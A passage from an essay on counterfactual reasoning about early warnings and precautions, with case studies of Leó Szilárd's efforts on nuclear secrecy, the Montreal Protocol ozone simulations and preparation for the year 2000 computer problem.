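Fearon later suggested considering only counterfactuals in which the cause and effect are close together in time and space. Lebow replies that this would rule out some of the most important uses of counterfactuals. The restriction is especially a problem for studying early action, which aims to affect events decades away. One way around it is to assess near and distant effects separately. For example, a historian may be able to judge whether Szilárd's requests for secrecy delayed a publication by some months, but will have much less confidence about whether the delay changed the war.

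### Tracing the steps that did happen

Documents can show what led to what, though they can't record what would have happened otherwise. Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case against evidence for each step between cause and effect. Suppose an engineer warned a county in 1970 that its dam's spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, was too small. The county enlarged the spillway in 1985, and a large flood passed safely in 1990. Her admirers claim her warning led to the work, while sceptics credit the state's dam inspections, which began in 1980.

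Political scientists distinguish four tests by how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true and if it were false. Straw-in-the-wind evidence is slightly more likely if the claim is true, so it can't settle the question. A true claim almost always passes a hoop test, so failing one is strong evidence against a claim, but passing helps only a little. Smoking-gun evidence would rarely turn up if the claim were false, so finding it strongly supports the claim, but many true claims have no such evidence. Passing a doubly decisive test strongly supports a claim, and failing it nearly rules the claim out.

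The probabilities in the table are invented. They apply to someone who starts out 20 per cent confident that the warning led to the work.

| Test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | If it is false | Confidence if found | Confidence if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The engineer was well known locally | 70% | 50% | 26% | 13% |
| Hoop | Officials read her report before deciding | 95% | 40% | 37% | 2% |
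| Smoking gun | Minutes in which officials give her report as their reason | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | Full planning files that start from her report and never mention inspections | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' theorem. Write $H$ for the claim and $E$ for the evidence. Then

$$\frac{\Pr(H\mid E)}{\Pr(\bar H\mid E)}=\frac{\Pr(H)}{\Pr(\bar H)}\times\frac{\Pr(E\mid H)}{\Pr(E\mid \bar H)}$$

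Someone who is 20 per cent confident in the claim starts with odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The minutes are 15 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so the odds rise to 3.75, a probability of 79 per cent.

The claim also passes the hoop test, but that does not justify multiplying these odds again. Officials who gave the report as their reason must have read it, so multiplying again would count the same fact twice and wrongly raise confidence to 90 per cent.

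The result also depends on how far we trust the minutes. If the officials tended to flatter a respected engineer, there might be a 10 per cent chance of finding such minutes even if inspections had prompted the work. Confidence would rise only to 43 per cent. This is a common difficulty. Lebow and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein searched archives in four countries for a book on Cold War crises and still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some of Kennedy's and Khrushchev's key decisions. Khrushchev had told various officials what they wanted to hear.

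Missing evidence counts against a claim only if the evidence would probably have survived. If the county's archive burned down in 1988, the missing minutes are no reason to doubt the engineer's influence.

Process tracing can also give too much credit to an action that merely came first. Even if the warning led to the work in 1985, inspectors might have forced the county to do the same work before the flood. If there was a 60 per cent chance of this, and the old spillway would certainly have failed, the chance that the warning saved the dam is $0.79\times0.4$, or about 32 per cent. Levy therefore wants historians to combine process tracing with counterfactual analysis, and with comparison wherever similar cases exist. Here, they could check how soon neighbouring counties enlarged their spillways after inspections began.

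### How knowing the outcome distorts the estimate

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and listed four possible outcomes. He didn't tell one group the result, and he told each of the other four groups that a different one of the listed outcomes had occurred. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

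Students who did not know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while those who believed it had happened gave it 57 per cent. The figures for a Gurkha victory were 21 and 38 per cent. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but the bias remained.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember higher figures than they had given for events they believed had happened.

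Hindsight bias can make an ignored warning seem obviously correct after a disaster, even if the evidence for it was weak at the time. It also makes people more likely to dismiss a warning as a false alarm when precautions prevented the disaster.

Experts also tend to judge counterfactuals by whether they suit their theories. Lebow reports a survey of international relations specialists in which those with the most faith in theories such as nuclear deterrence were the most dismissive of plausible alternative histories and the most likely to argue that later events would have put history back on course. The procedure requires looking for such events, but experts can also use this step to protect a theory.

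Lebow and Tetlock tested whether thinking about alternatives in more detail would change experts' minds. They asked one group of foreign policy experts how inevitable the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis had been. A second group answered the same question after reading about three points at which the crisis might have taken a different turn. A third group also read an argument for the plausibility of each turn. The more detail the experts received, the less inevitable they thought the outcome was.

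The wording of the question also affected experts' answers. Lebow and Tetlock asked them when some form of peaceful ending became inevitable, and when every more violent ending became impossible. Both questions should get the same answer, because anyone who gives peace an 80 per cent chance should give all the violent endings together 20 per cent. Yet experts judged a different outcome substantially more likely when asked about violence.

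Experts who see an outcome as less inevitable after reading details may be correcting hindsight bias, but they may also be overcorrecting. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73 per cent. Dividing the same event into vivid parts made it seem more likely.

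Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, recommends imagined scenarios as a defence against hindsight bias and overconfidence. Such scenarios probably help people notice alternatives, but if people judge an outcome more likely because they heard a detailed story about it, their estimate still needs correcting. One remedy is to describe the actual outcome in as much detail as the alternatives, and then make the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 100 per cent.

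Asking people to explain how the opposite could have happened also helps. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff told people the results of scientific experiments, and those who had to give such an explanation exaggerated the predictability of the results less. A researcher studying early action could go further and give the documents from before the outcome to someone who doesn't know how the case ended, which is easier with obscure cases than with famous ones.

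### The historians' objection

Many historians think counterfactual history is a mistake. E. H. Carr, the historian of Soviet Russia, dismissed it as a parlour game in *What Is History?* (1961). Richard Evans, a historian of modern Germany, argued in *Altered Pasts* (2013) that it is full of wishful thinking. Levy divides the objection into three charges: that authors choose turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what would have followed, and reach conclusions that suit their own views.

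Ferguson suggested that if Britain had stayed out of the war in 1914, continental Europe could have become something like today's European Union. Lebow points out that this would have required Germany to defeat both France and Russia, treat its neighbours well, fight no further wars in Europe and become a liberal country. Ferguson doesn't explain how a German victory would have led to this result.

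Careful authors also disagree. Lebow thinks the First World War would almost certainly not have happened without the assassination, while the historian Paul Schroeder thinks preventing the war would have taken too many difficult changes.

The best reply to critics of counterfactuals is that historians can hardly avoid them. A historian who writes that a warning caused a county to rebuild its spillway normally implies that without the warning the county would probably not have rebuilt it, or not then. Carr himself called history a study of causes, and Lebow notes that when Carr blamed Stalin for hijacking the Russian Revolution, he implied that socialism would have developed differently under someone else. Levy allows one exception. Calling a cause sufficient for an outcome implies nothing definite about what would have happened without it, because another sufficient cause may have been present.

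Historians can also test some counterfactuals against documents. After the Cuban missile crisis, former officials maintained that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had shown more resolve beforehand. But Soviet evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested that Khrushchev had expected Kennedy to invade Cuba, and that he sent the missiles secretly because he feared the American navy would stop them. If so, a tougher Kennedy might have given him more reason to send them.

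This reply does not answer the charge of wishful thinking. People who carried out or paid for early work have an interest in believing that it mattered, and their critics may have the opposite interest. Levy recommends testing each counterfactual against its competitors. The engineer's admirers should therefore write the most convincing history they can in which the county enlarges its spillway without her, and then look for evidence that would distinguish it from their own account. Suppose they found that state inspectors had ordered the work done by 1988, and had withdrawn the order because the county had already done it. They would then have to concede that the dam would probably have survived without her warning.

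## Leó Szilárd and nuclear weapons, 1933 to 1942

Leó Szilárd's attempts to prepare for nuclear weapons are documented well enough for historians to judge what would have happened without them. AI Impacts ranked his case first in its 2020 survey, although Sinick had dismissed it in 2013 as too obvious a prediction.

Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, describes how Szilárd thought of a chain reaction at a London traffic light in September 1933. If a neutron made a nucleus release two neutrons, those two could make two more nuclei do the same, and so on. After eighty doublings the reaction would reach about $2^{80}$, or $10^{24}$, nuclei, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium. But nobody knew of a nucleus that behaved this way. The German chemist Otto Hahn did not discover fission, in which a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, until December 1938.

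Between those dates the idea was far from obvious. Ord names only one other person who had it, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. After news of fission came out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week. Sinick was therefore right about 1939 but wrong about the patent Szilárd filed in 1934, because the prediction behind it looks trivial only to people who know about fission.

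The survey's high score fits the patent much better than it fits Szilárd's later actions. The table compares three of his actions, based mainly on the AI Impacts profile.

| Feature | Patent, 1934 | Secrecy campaign, 1939–40 | Letter to Roosevelt, 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | High | High | High |
| Scientific concern | Almost none | Growing, but Fermi was doubtful | Growing, but Fermi was doubtful |
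| Complexity of prediction | High; relied on an unknown process | Lower; fission was known | Lower, but involved guessing German plans |
| Specificity of solution | Moderate; might have led to useful research | High; mainly slowed foreign research | Moderate; paid for research |
| Feedback | Little | Some; he could see who published | Some; he could see what the government did |
| Years before the first bomb | 11 | 5 to 6 | 6 |

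It is unclear how far ahead Szilárd was looking, even with the patent. AI Impacts thinks he may well have expected nuclear weapons to take fifteen years or more. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that Szilárd worried less about Germany in 1934 than in 1939, and that it is hard to say how concrete a threat he had in mind because the patent was so speculative.

### The secret patent

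A patent normally makes an invention public, but British law allowed an inventor to assign a weapons patent to the Crown and have it kept secret. The War Office turned Szilárd down. In February 1936 the Admiralty accepted, after he wrote that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". (Hargittai dates the transfer to 1934, the year Szilárd filed the patent.)

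Historians disagree about what Szilárd wanted from the patent. Hargittai says he was trying to keep the idea of an atomic bomb from the public. Wellerstein thinks he mainly wanted to interest the British authorities, who might pay for research once an application for a secret military patent had forced experts to examine the idea. Grace leaves the question open but finds that the patent achieved neither aim. MIRI published her conclusions with her 2015 report on Szilárd and warns that nobody had separately vetted them.

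The officials had good reason to do nothing. Szilárd had predicted that a nuclear process could sustain a chain reaction if it used one neutron and released more than one. He didn't know which process would do this, and no experiment supported his guesses. The patent also included reactions that would release no energy and particles that turned out to be unstable. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary" and thinks readers today see only the visionary because they skip the mistakes.

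The Admiralty did nothing with Szilárd's patent, so it would have acted no differently if he had never filed it. If he had published it, physicists would probably have ignored it for the same reasons the War Office did. According to Wellerstein, the patent's one lasting effect was to help keep Szilárd interested in chain reactions, so he was better prepared than anyone else when the news of fission came. But he might have stayed interested without a patent.

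The patent might have done more harm if it had succeeded. Szilárd wanted to bombard one element after another with neutrons, starting with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. With government money he might have reached uranium and discovered fission in the mid-1930s. Fermi's team had already split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Germany would then have had several years of peace in which to start a bomb programme. Hargittai reports that Szilárd was later glad he had not begun the search in Britain, because it might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

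### Asking physicists not to publish

Szilárd realised at once that fission might be the process he had been looking for, but a bad cold delayed him, and others had the idea before he recovered. He then asked physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions. Those he approached in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused. Joliot-Curie's team published two papers in *Nature*, on 18 March and 22 April 1939. In the second, they reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons, which was one too high, but a chain reaction was clearly possible.

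Grace concludes that this publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The timing in Germany supports her conclusion. Popp and de Klerk (2023) report in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that the head of research at the Army Ordnance Office responded to Joliot-Curie's March paper by telling his staff to collect everything published on fission. In April the chemist Paul Harteck wrote to the office about a possible explosive, and two Göttingen physicists wrote to the research ministry. Officials called a meeting of experts the same month.

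If Joliot-Curie had agreed to delay publication, someone in Germany would probably have detected the extra neutrons within months. German scientists had discovered fission themselves, and Szilárd had needed only a small apparatus to detect the neutrons. Joliot-Curie's paper therefore started the German project only a little earlier than other discoveries would have.

That refusal largely ended the first campaign for secrecy, but Szilárd had more success in 1940. He persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement of how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Louis Turner not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb. American journals began to hold back papers on fission, and the government later took over the review system. Wellerstein considers the secrecy campaign Szilárd's most important contribution, because it led to lasting institutions.

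Some important results were published anyway, and their effect in Germany is good evidence of what effect the withheld results would have had. In June 1940 the American physicists Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, which decays into element 94, later named plutonium. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) explains that this paper corrected the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who had proposed making a bomb from element 93. Germany had learned of a route to the bomb that avoided the enormous task of separating the two kinds of uranium. Yet the Germans had not followed up the result by February 1942, when the Army's report on the project praised the prospects of element 94 but cited no working papers on it.

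### Whether graphite would have given Germany a bomb

The graphite measurement is the usual example of a secret that changed the war. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The Americans used graphite, but the Germans rejected it after the physicist Walther Bothe measured its absorption in January 1941, and relied on heavy water, which was very scarce. Ord follows the older view that Bothe erred, possibly because his sample was impure, and that Germany never discovered the mistake. If so, publishing Fermi's paper might have corrected it, and secrecy kept Germany from building a reactor. This account requires that publication would have changed the German decision, that graphite would have produced a working reactor, and that the reactor would have led to a bomb in time.

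Physicists express a nucleus's absorption of neutrons as a cross section, the effective size of the target it presents to a neutron, measured in millibarns. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reports that Fermi's figure for carbon in April 1940 was 3.0 millibarns, the same figure that Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project, had predicted. Bothe's figure was 7.5, plus or minus 1. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could work only if the figure was below 7.8.

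Bothe worked out absorption from $L$, a measure of how far neutrons travel through the material before it captures them, using

$$\sigma_a=\frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume, and $\sigma_s$ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. Bothe used 4 barns for $\sigma_s$, but the correct figure is about 4.9. So he calculated the absorption of his graphite as 9.2 millibarns instead of 7.7, which was about a fifth too high. The Americans used nearly the same wrong value for $\sigma_s$.

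Bothe then burned some graphite and measured how many neutrons the ash absorbed, so he could subtract the effect of impurities. He didn't know that boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, escapes during burning. Fermi did the same experiment within two weeks of Bothe and was also puzzled to find too little boron. The air gaps that Heisenberg later blamed for Bothe's result had almost no effect. If air had made up even 1 per cent of the volume, the measured absorption would have more than doubled.

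German scientists found the boron in graphite without Fermi's help. Wilhelm Hanle, one of the Göttingen physicists, reported it in April 1941, and the Army's reviewers acknowledged it in February 1942. They still rejected graphite because they thought it practically impossible to make a purer kind. Soviet physicists had described graphite's qualities as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but according to Ord, nobody who could have used this information seems to have noticed it.

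(Popp and colleagues date the choice of heavy water to May 1940, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it followed from Bothe's measurement eight months later. The Army may have preferred heavy water from the start and treated Bothe's result as confirmation.)

The idea that graphite would have given Germany a reactor is much weaker. Park and colleagues' corrected figures in the table show how much worse German graphite was. The figures give the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined.

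| Material | Absorption, millibarns | Impurities, parts per million of boron |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, tested by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX graphite | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer graphite | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American AGOT graphite, made for the first reactor | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | 0 |

The Americans got purer graphite mostly because they found better raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, two physicists visited the Speer company in Pennsylvania, which was using unusually pure petroleum coke from a nearby refinery. With Speer's graphite, Fermi came very close to a chain reaction in May 1942. Another company then used hotter furnaces to make even purer graphite. Heat removes most impurities but not boron, so Germany could not have purified its own graphite the same way. American coke had stopped arriving in Germany in January 1940, and German steelmakers were already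 short of coke. Park and colleagues conclude that a reactor made with Siemens graphite would have been impractically large. If the German Army had trusted Fermi's figure, it might have wasted scarce coke on one.

A working reactor would still have left Germany far from a bomb. A reactor makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 0.3 megawatts, so it would have needed more than seventy years to make that much. The three reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, ran at 250 megawatts each and together could make it in about eleven days. Germany would have had to build something similar, probably underground, and a plant to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel. It also had no working cyclotron of its own to make the first plutonium samples for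 study.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb during the war. They think it might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about the middle of 1940, six months before Bothe's graphite experiment.

### Why Germany gave up on the bomb

Germany spent about 10 million marks on uranium research during the whole war and employed fewer than a hundred people, according to Popp and de Klerk. By the end of 1941 the Red Army had pushed the Germans back from Moscow and the United States had entered the war. The Army Ordnance Office decided to support only research that would produce results within about nine months. It reviewed the uranium project in February 1942 and handed it over to civilians. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard the scientists' reports, concluded that Germany would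 not have a bomb before the war ended, and funded the V-2 rocket instead.

Historians agree on most of this but disagree about how hard the scientists tried. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the project, thinks they did the best they could with the resources they had. In his view, the government saw little need for a new weapon while it was winning and couldn't wait for one once it began to lose. Popp and de Klerk argue that the scientists deliberately held back so that politicians would not become interested in a bomb. They point out that no one in the project worked on plutonium or on the physics of an explosion. But the scientists would have left the same gaps if they had been neither asked to design a bomb nor eager to do so. Popp and de Klerk concede in their 2026 paper with Reed that nobody will ever know the motive.

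Walker argues that the German project lacked money and industrial capacity, while Popp and de Klerk argue that it lacked the will. American papers on graphite would have supplied none of these, so the effect of secrecy does not depend on who is right. Grace judged that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the project in expectation but may not have made much difference, because it fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The research on graphite published since then supports her doubts.

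### The letter to Roosevelt

In August 1939 Szilárd persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and urging the United States to take up the research. Roosevelt received it in October and set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium. Hargittai repeats the popular view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Grace and Wellerstein accept that the letter led to the committee but dispute that the committee led to the bomb.

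The committee's job was to pay for experiments that would show whether reactors or bombs were feasible. By about 1941 American officials had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort, but British scientists persuaded them otherwise. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, had written a memorandum explaining how a small amount of nearly pure uranium-235 could explode. The British government set up the MAUD Committee to examine the idea. It first met on 10 April 1940 and approved its reports on 15 July 1941, according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). It concluded that a bomb was feasible for the United States but too big a project for Britain.

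Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, filed the British report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told Ernest Lawrence, an influential physicist at Berkeley, about the findings. They also reached Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took control of the work from the committee and pushed it towards production, which began in late 1942.

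If Szilárd and Einstein had never sent the letter, Frisch and Peierls would still have written their memorandum, since neither the letter nor the American committee had prompted it. The British would still have needed American industry, so they would have had good reason to keep trying until someone in Washington listened. Lawrence had also discussed a plutonium bomb in a report to the American government in July 1941, before Oliphant's visit.

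Wellerstein goes further and doubts that the letter much affected whether or when the United States built the bomb. He thinks a similar committee would have formed without it, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already interested, or at the latest in Bush's organisation, founded in 1940. The real committee may even have caused delay, because without Briggs the British report might have gone straight to someone who would read it.

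Wellerstein calls this speculative. He allows that the committee may have helped by keeping scientists working on uranium when they would otherwise have moved to other war work. Its first grant, of $6,000, also paid for materials for Fermi and Szilárd's experiments. Without the letter, Fermi might not have had his graphite in April 1940, and so might have had no measurement to keep secret. The first bomb was ready only a month before Japan surrendered, so if the letter brought the bomb forward by even three months, it may have determined whether the United States used the bomb in that war.

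### How much influence scientists had

Szilárd had less success later in the war, when he wanted to restrain the government. In *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue that expertise, prestige and access to leaders are not enough, and that people can reliably affect decisions only if they make them themselves. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews their evidence. In 1944 Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt told Bohr he agreed, but the next month he and Churchill decided to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. In 1945 Szilárd tried to stop the use of the bomb on Japanese cities, first by talking to Oppenheimer and then with a petition that probably never reached President Truman.

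Langosco accepts only a weaker conclusion, that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. A reader of his review objected that Bohr and Szilárd had failed because they attempted something very hard. Szilárd also had bad luck, since Roosevelt died just as Szilárd had found a way to get a memorandum to him.

The origin of the British programme is a counterexample to Burja and Lerangis's stronger claim. Frisch and Peierls had no official position, yet within weeks of their memorandum a government committee was studying the bomb. Oliphant, a visiting foreigner, then helped change American policy. All three men offered a weapon to governments at war, while Bohr and Szilárd asked governments to give up an advantage. People outside government may therefore be able to start a programme that leaders want but have much less power to restrain it afterwards.

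### Fear of a German bomb

Szilárd and Einstein's warning was reasonable in 1939. Germany had discovered fission and soon had the world's first military office for nuclear research. But the Allies kept fearing a German bomb long after the German Army had lost interest. The review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* calls the period from autumn 1941 to mid-1942 pivotal for both sides. The Americans committed themselves to building a bomb just as the Germans gave it low priority. In Walker's view, the German project matters mainly because fear of it spurred the Allied effort.

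Some Allied scientists saw signs that the danger of a German bomb was small. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed full time. Peierls went through the German journals for the first few years of the war and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), the British intelligence scientist R. V. Jones noticed that papers written in 1940 or 1941 had not gone to journals until early 1942. He inferred that Germany had tried to build a bomb and decided it was impracticable.

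Military History Now's subtitle seems to overstate the case by suggesting that sharing such news might have prevented the atomic age. Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the American bomb, warned in March 1944 that a revealing German paper might be a deliberate deception. No careful government would have stopped work because of a few journals while at war with Germany. The Americans could have spied on the German project earlier and more thoroughly, but even good news might not have stopped their own project. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the threat, yet the Americans continued their project and used the bomb against Japan.

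Szilárd probably bears little responsibility for this race, for the same reason that he deserves little credit for the Manhattan Project. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb independently of him, and their work influenced governments more. But anyone who credits the Einstein letter with starting the Manhattan Project must also hold Szilárd largely responsible for the race, which Germany had hardly entered.

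### A sensible precaution with an unintended reader

Keeping Fermi's graphite result out of print was a good decision that changed very little. In April 1940 an American physicist might have given a 50 per cent chance that publication would lead Germany to choose graphite, a 50 per cent chance that graphite would then give it a reactor, and a 20 per cent chance that the reactor would lead to a bomb in time. Together these give a 5 per cent chance that the paper would help Germany get a bomb in time, and withholding it did little harm by comparison. Given what historians know now, 30, 5 and 5 per cent would be more reasonable, which makes the combined chance less than one in a thousand. The figures are illustrative, but the large drop comes from facts about German coke, industry and war planning that Szilárd could not have known.

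Secrecy also had an effect in the Soviet Union, which Szilárd was not thinking about. Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals and, as Ord reports, realised that the United States must be working on a bomb. The Soviet Union had cut back its nuclear research when Germany invaded, but expanded it again from 1942. Soviet spies provided far more information than the missing papers did, so the secrecy probably brought the first Soviet test, in August 1949, forward by little if at all. The German scientists from whom Szilárd was trying to hide the research, by contrast, did not explore even the published route to plutonium.

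## Cases where the alternative history can be estimated from data

Historians have to judge what Szilárd changed mostly from letters, committee records and a few measurements. For some other early actions, researchers have made numerical estimates of what would have happened without them. Atmospheric scientists have simulated a world in which people kept making ozone-destroying chemicals. Countries prepared so unevenly for the year 2000 computer problem that we can compare those that did a lot with those that did little. Demographers have used other countries' records to construct a model of China without birth limits.

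### Simulating a world without the ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift unchanged into the stratosphere, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks them up and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

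$$\mathrm{Cl+O_3\to ClO+O_2},\qquad \mathrm{ClO+O\to Cl+O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before something removes it.

Public alarm led to a ban on CFCs in spray cans by the late 1970s, but by 1980 CFC production was rising again as manufacturers used more of them in refrigerators and foam. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The threat was far worse than forecast, according to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020). Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and later amendments ended most of the remaining production.

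*What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulates the atmosphere up to 2065, assuming that CFC production had grown by 3 per cent a year from 1974. The model calculates chemistry, sunlight and winds together, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere, which changes the winds and the rate of further loss. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. At noon in midsummer, a fair-skinned person in a city such as Washington would burn in about 5 minutes instead of 15.

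The simulation also shows ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holding steady until about 2053 and then almost vanishing within five years, which few people would have guessed. By then, air rising faster from below has cooled the region enough to start the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

Scientists can't check that collapse against observations, but they can check the simulation of the world with the treaty. McKenzie, Bernhard and colleagues (2019), in *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements*, compared ultraviolet readings from 17 sites with simulations with and without the treaty. According to the summary in *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions*, the readings for 1996 to 2018 showed little or no trend, as the simulation with the treaty had predicted.

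### How far emissions would have grown

The ozone saved by an action is the difference between two outcomes:

$$\text{ozone saved}=f(E_1)-f(E_0)$$

Here $E_1$ is the emissions that occurred, $E_0$ is the emissions there would have been without the action, and $f$ gives the ozone left after a given history of emissions. We can calculate $f$ from physics and chemistry, but not $E_0$, which depends on what customers, manufacturers and governments would have done. Small differences in the assumed growth rate of emissions also compound over time.

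| Yearly growth from 1974 | Production in 2020, as a multiple of 1974 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 |
| 3% | 3.9 |
| 5% | 9.4 |
| 7% | 22 |

CFC production had grown by 12 to 17 per cent a year before 1974, so 3 per cent looks cautious. In a 1996 simulation, Michael Prather and colleagues assumed roughly 7 per cent, and stratospheric chlorine reached nine parts per billion in about 2002. It reached that level in about 2019 in Newman and colleagues' simulation, and a third team expected it in about 2030. The estimated date of the same damage therefore varies by almost thirty years, depending on what each team guessed about the market.

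Newman and colleagues concede that nobody can predict how much CFC the atmosphere would have held. They suggest reading the simulation as a range of chlorine levels. Someone who expects slower CFC growth can use the simulated result for an earlier year, when there was less chlorine. This handles the uncertainty well but not perfectly, because carbon dioxide and other gases also change from year to year.

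Their scenario supposes that nobody gave an early warning about CFCs, so the difference between the two worlds includes the effects of Molina and Rowland's paper and the ban on spray cans, as well as the Protocol. This makes the simulation more useful for judging early action as a whole, but it overstates what the diplomats of 1987 achieved.

The projected 67 per cent ozone loss also assumes that people would have gone on making more CFCs every year, even when the sun burned them in a third of the usual time. British instruments had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since the 1950s, so someone would probably have found the hole even without Molina and Rowland's 1974 paper, and governments would then have had good reason to act. Acting late would still have meant lasting harm, because the main CFCs stay in the air for roughly fifty to a hundred years. The projection shows how dangerous unlimited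 CFCs were, but it is a poor estimate of what would have happened without the paper.

The model's technical faults matter less. It fixes sea temperatures in advance, and it leaves out chemistry in the lower atmosphere and the quicker breakdown of CFCs that faster circulation would have caused. A simpler model of very different design gave similar results from the same emissions.

Later work has added plants to the simulation. *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (2021) estimates that, without the treaty, ultraviolet damage to plants would have left 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon in plants and soils by the end of the century. This could have warmed the planet by a further 0.5 to 1.0 °C. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the total extra warming at 2.5 °C.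 But UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology's *Ban on CFCs protects plants ability to mitigate climate change* explains that the simulation again assumed 3 per cent annual growth in CFC use. The study adds evidence about how CFCs would have affected forests and farmland, but not about how fast their use would have grown.

### Comparing countries after the year 2000

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. AI Impacts considered this problem easy to fix even at a late stage. Each date was easy to correct, but programmers had to search enormous amounts of code to find them all. The US Commerce Department put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, or $360 per person, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Italy, South Korea and Russia started late and spent far less. Estimates at the time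 put Russian spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars, or only a few dollars per person.

Very little went wrong anywhere, and the countries that started late reported nothing worse than the well-prepared ones did. The United States, which had prepared thoroughly, lost some data from its spy satellites for a few days. One of the most serious known failures was in Britain, also well prepared, where a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

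The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that this showed most of the spending had been wasted. If the danger had been as great as governments claimed, unprepared places should have suffered far more than prepared ones. He could also point to differences within countries, since many small American businesses had done nothing and many schools were not ready a few months beforehand, yet they had hardly any trouble.

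Defenders of the spending reply that the unprepared countries also benefited from repairs made elsewhere. A Russian bank that bought its software from an American company received the company's repairs in the next update. Suppose that a country would have suffered 100 units of harm if nobody had made repairs, that shared repairs prevented 80, and that the country's own early work prevented another 15.

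| | Harm |
|---|---|
| Nobody repairs anything | 100 |
| The country starts late, but others repair shared software | 20 |
| The country also prepares early | 5 |

Comparing the last two rows gives 15 units as the benefit of preparing, although all the repairs together prevented 95. A finance minister can use this comparison to estimate what the country would lose by leaving the work to others, but not what would have happened if every country had done so.

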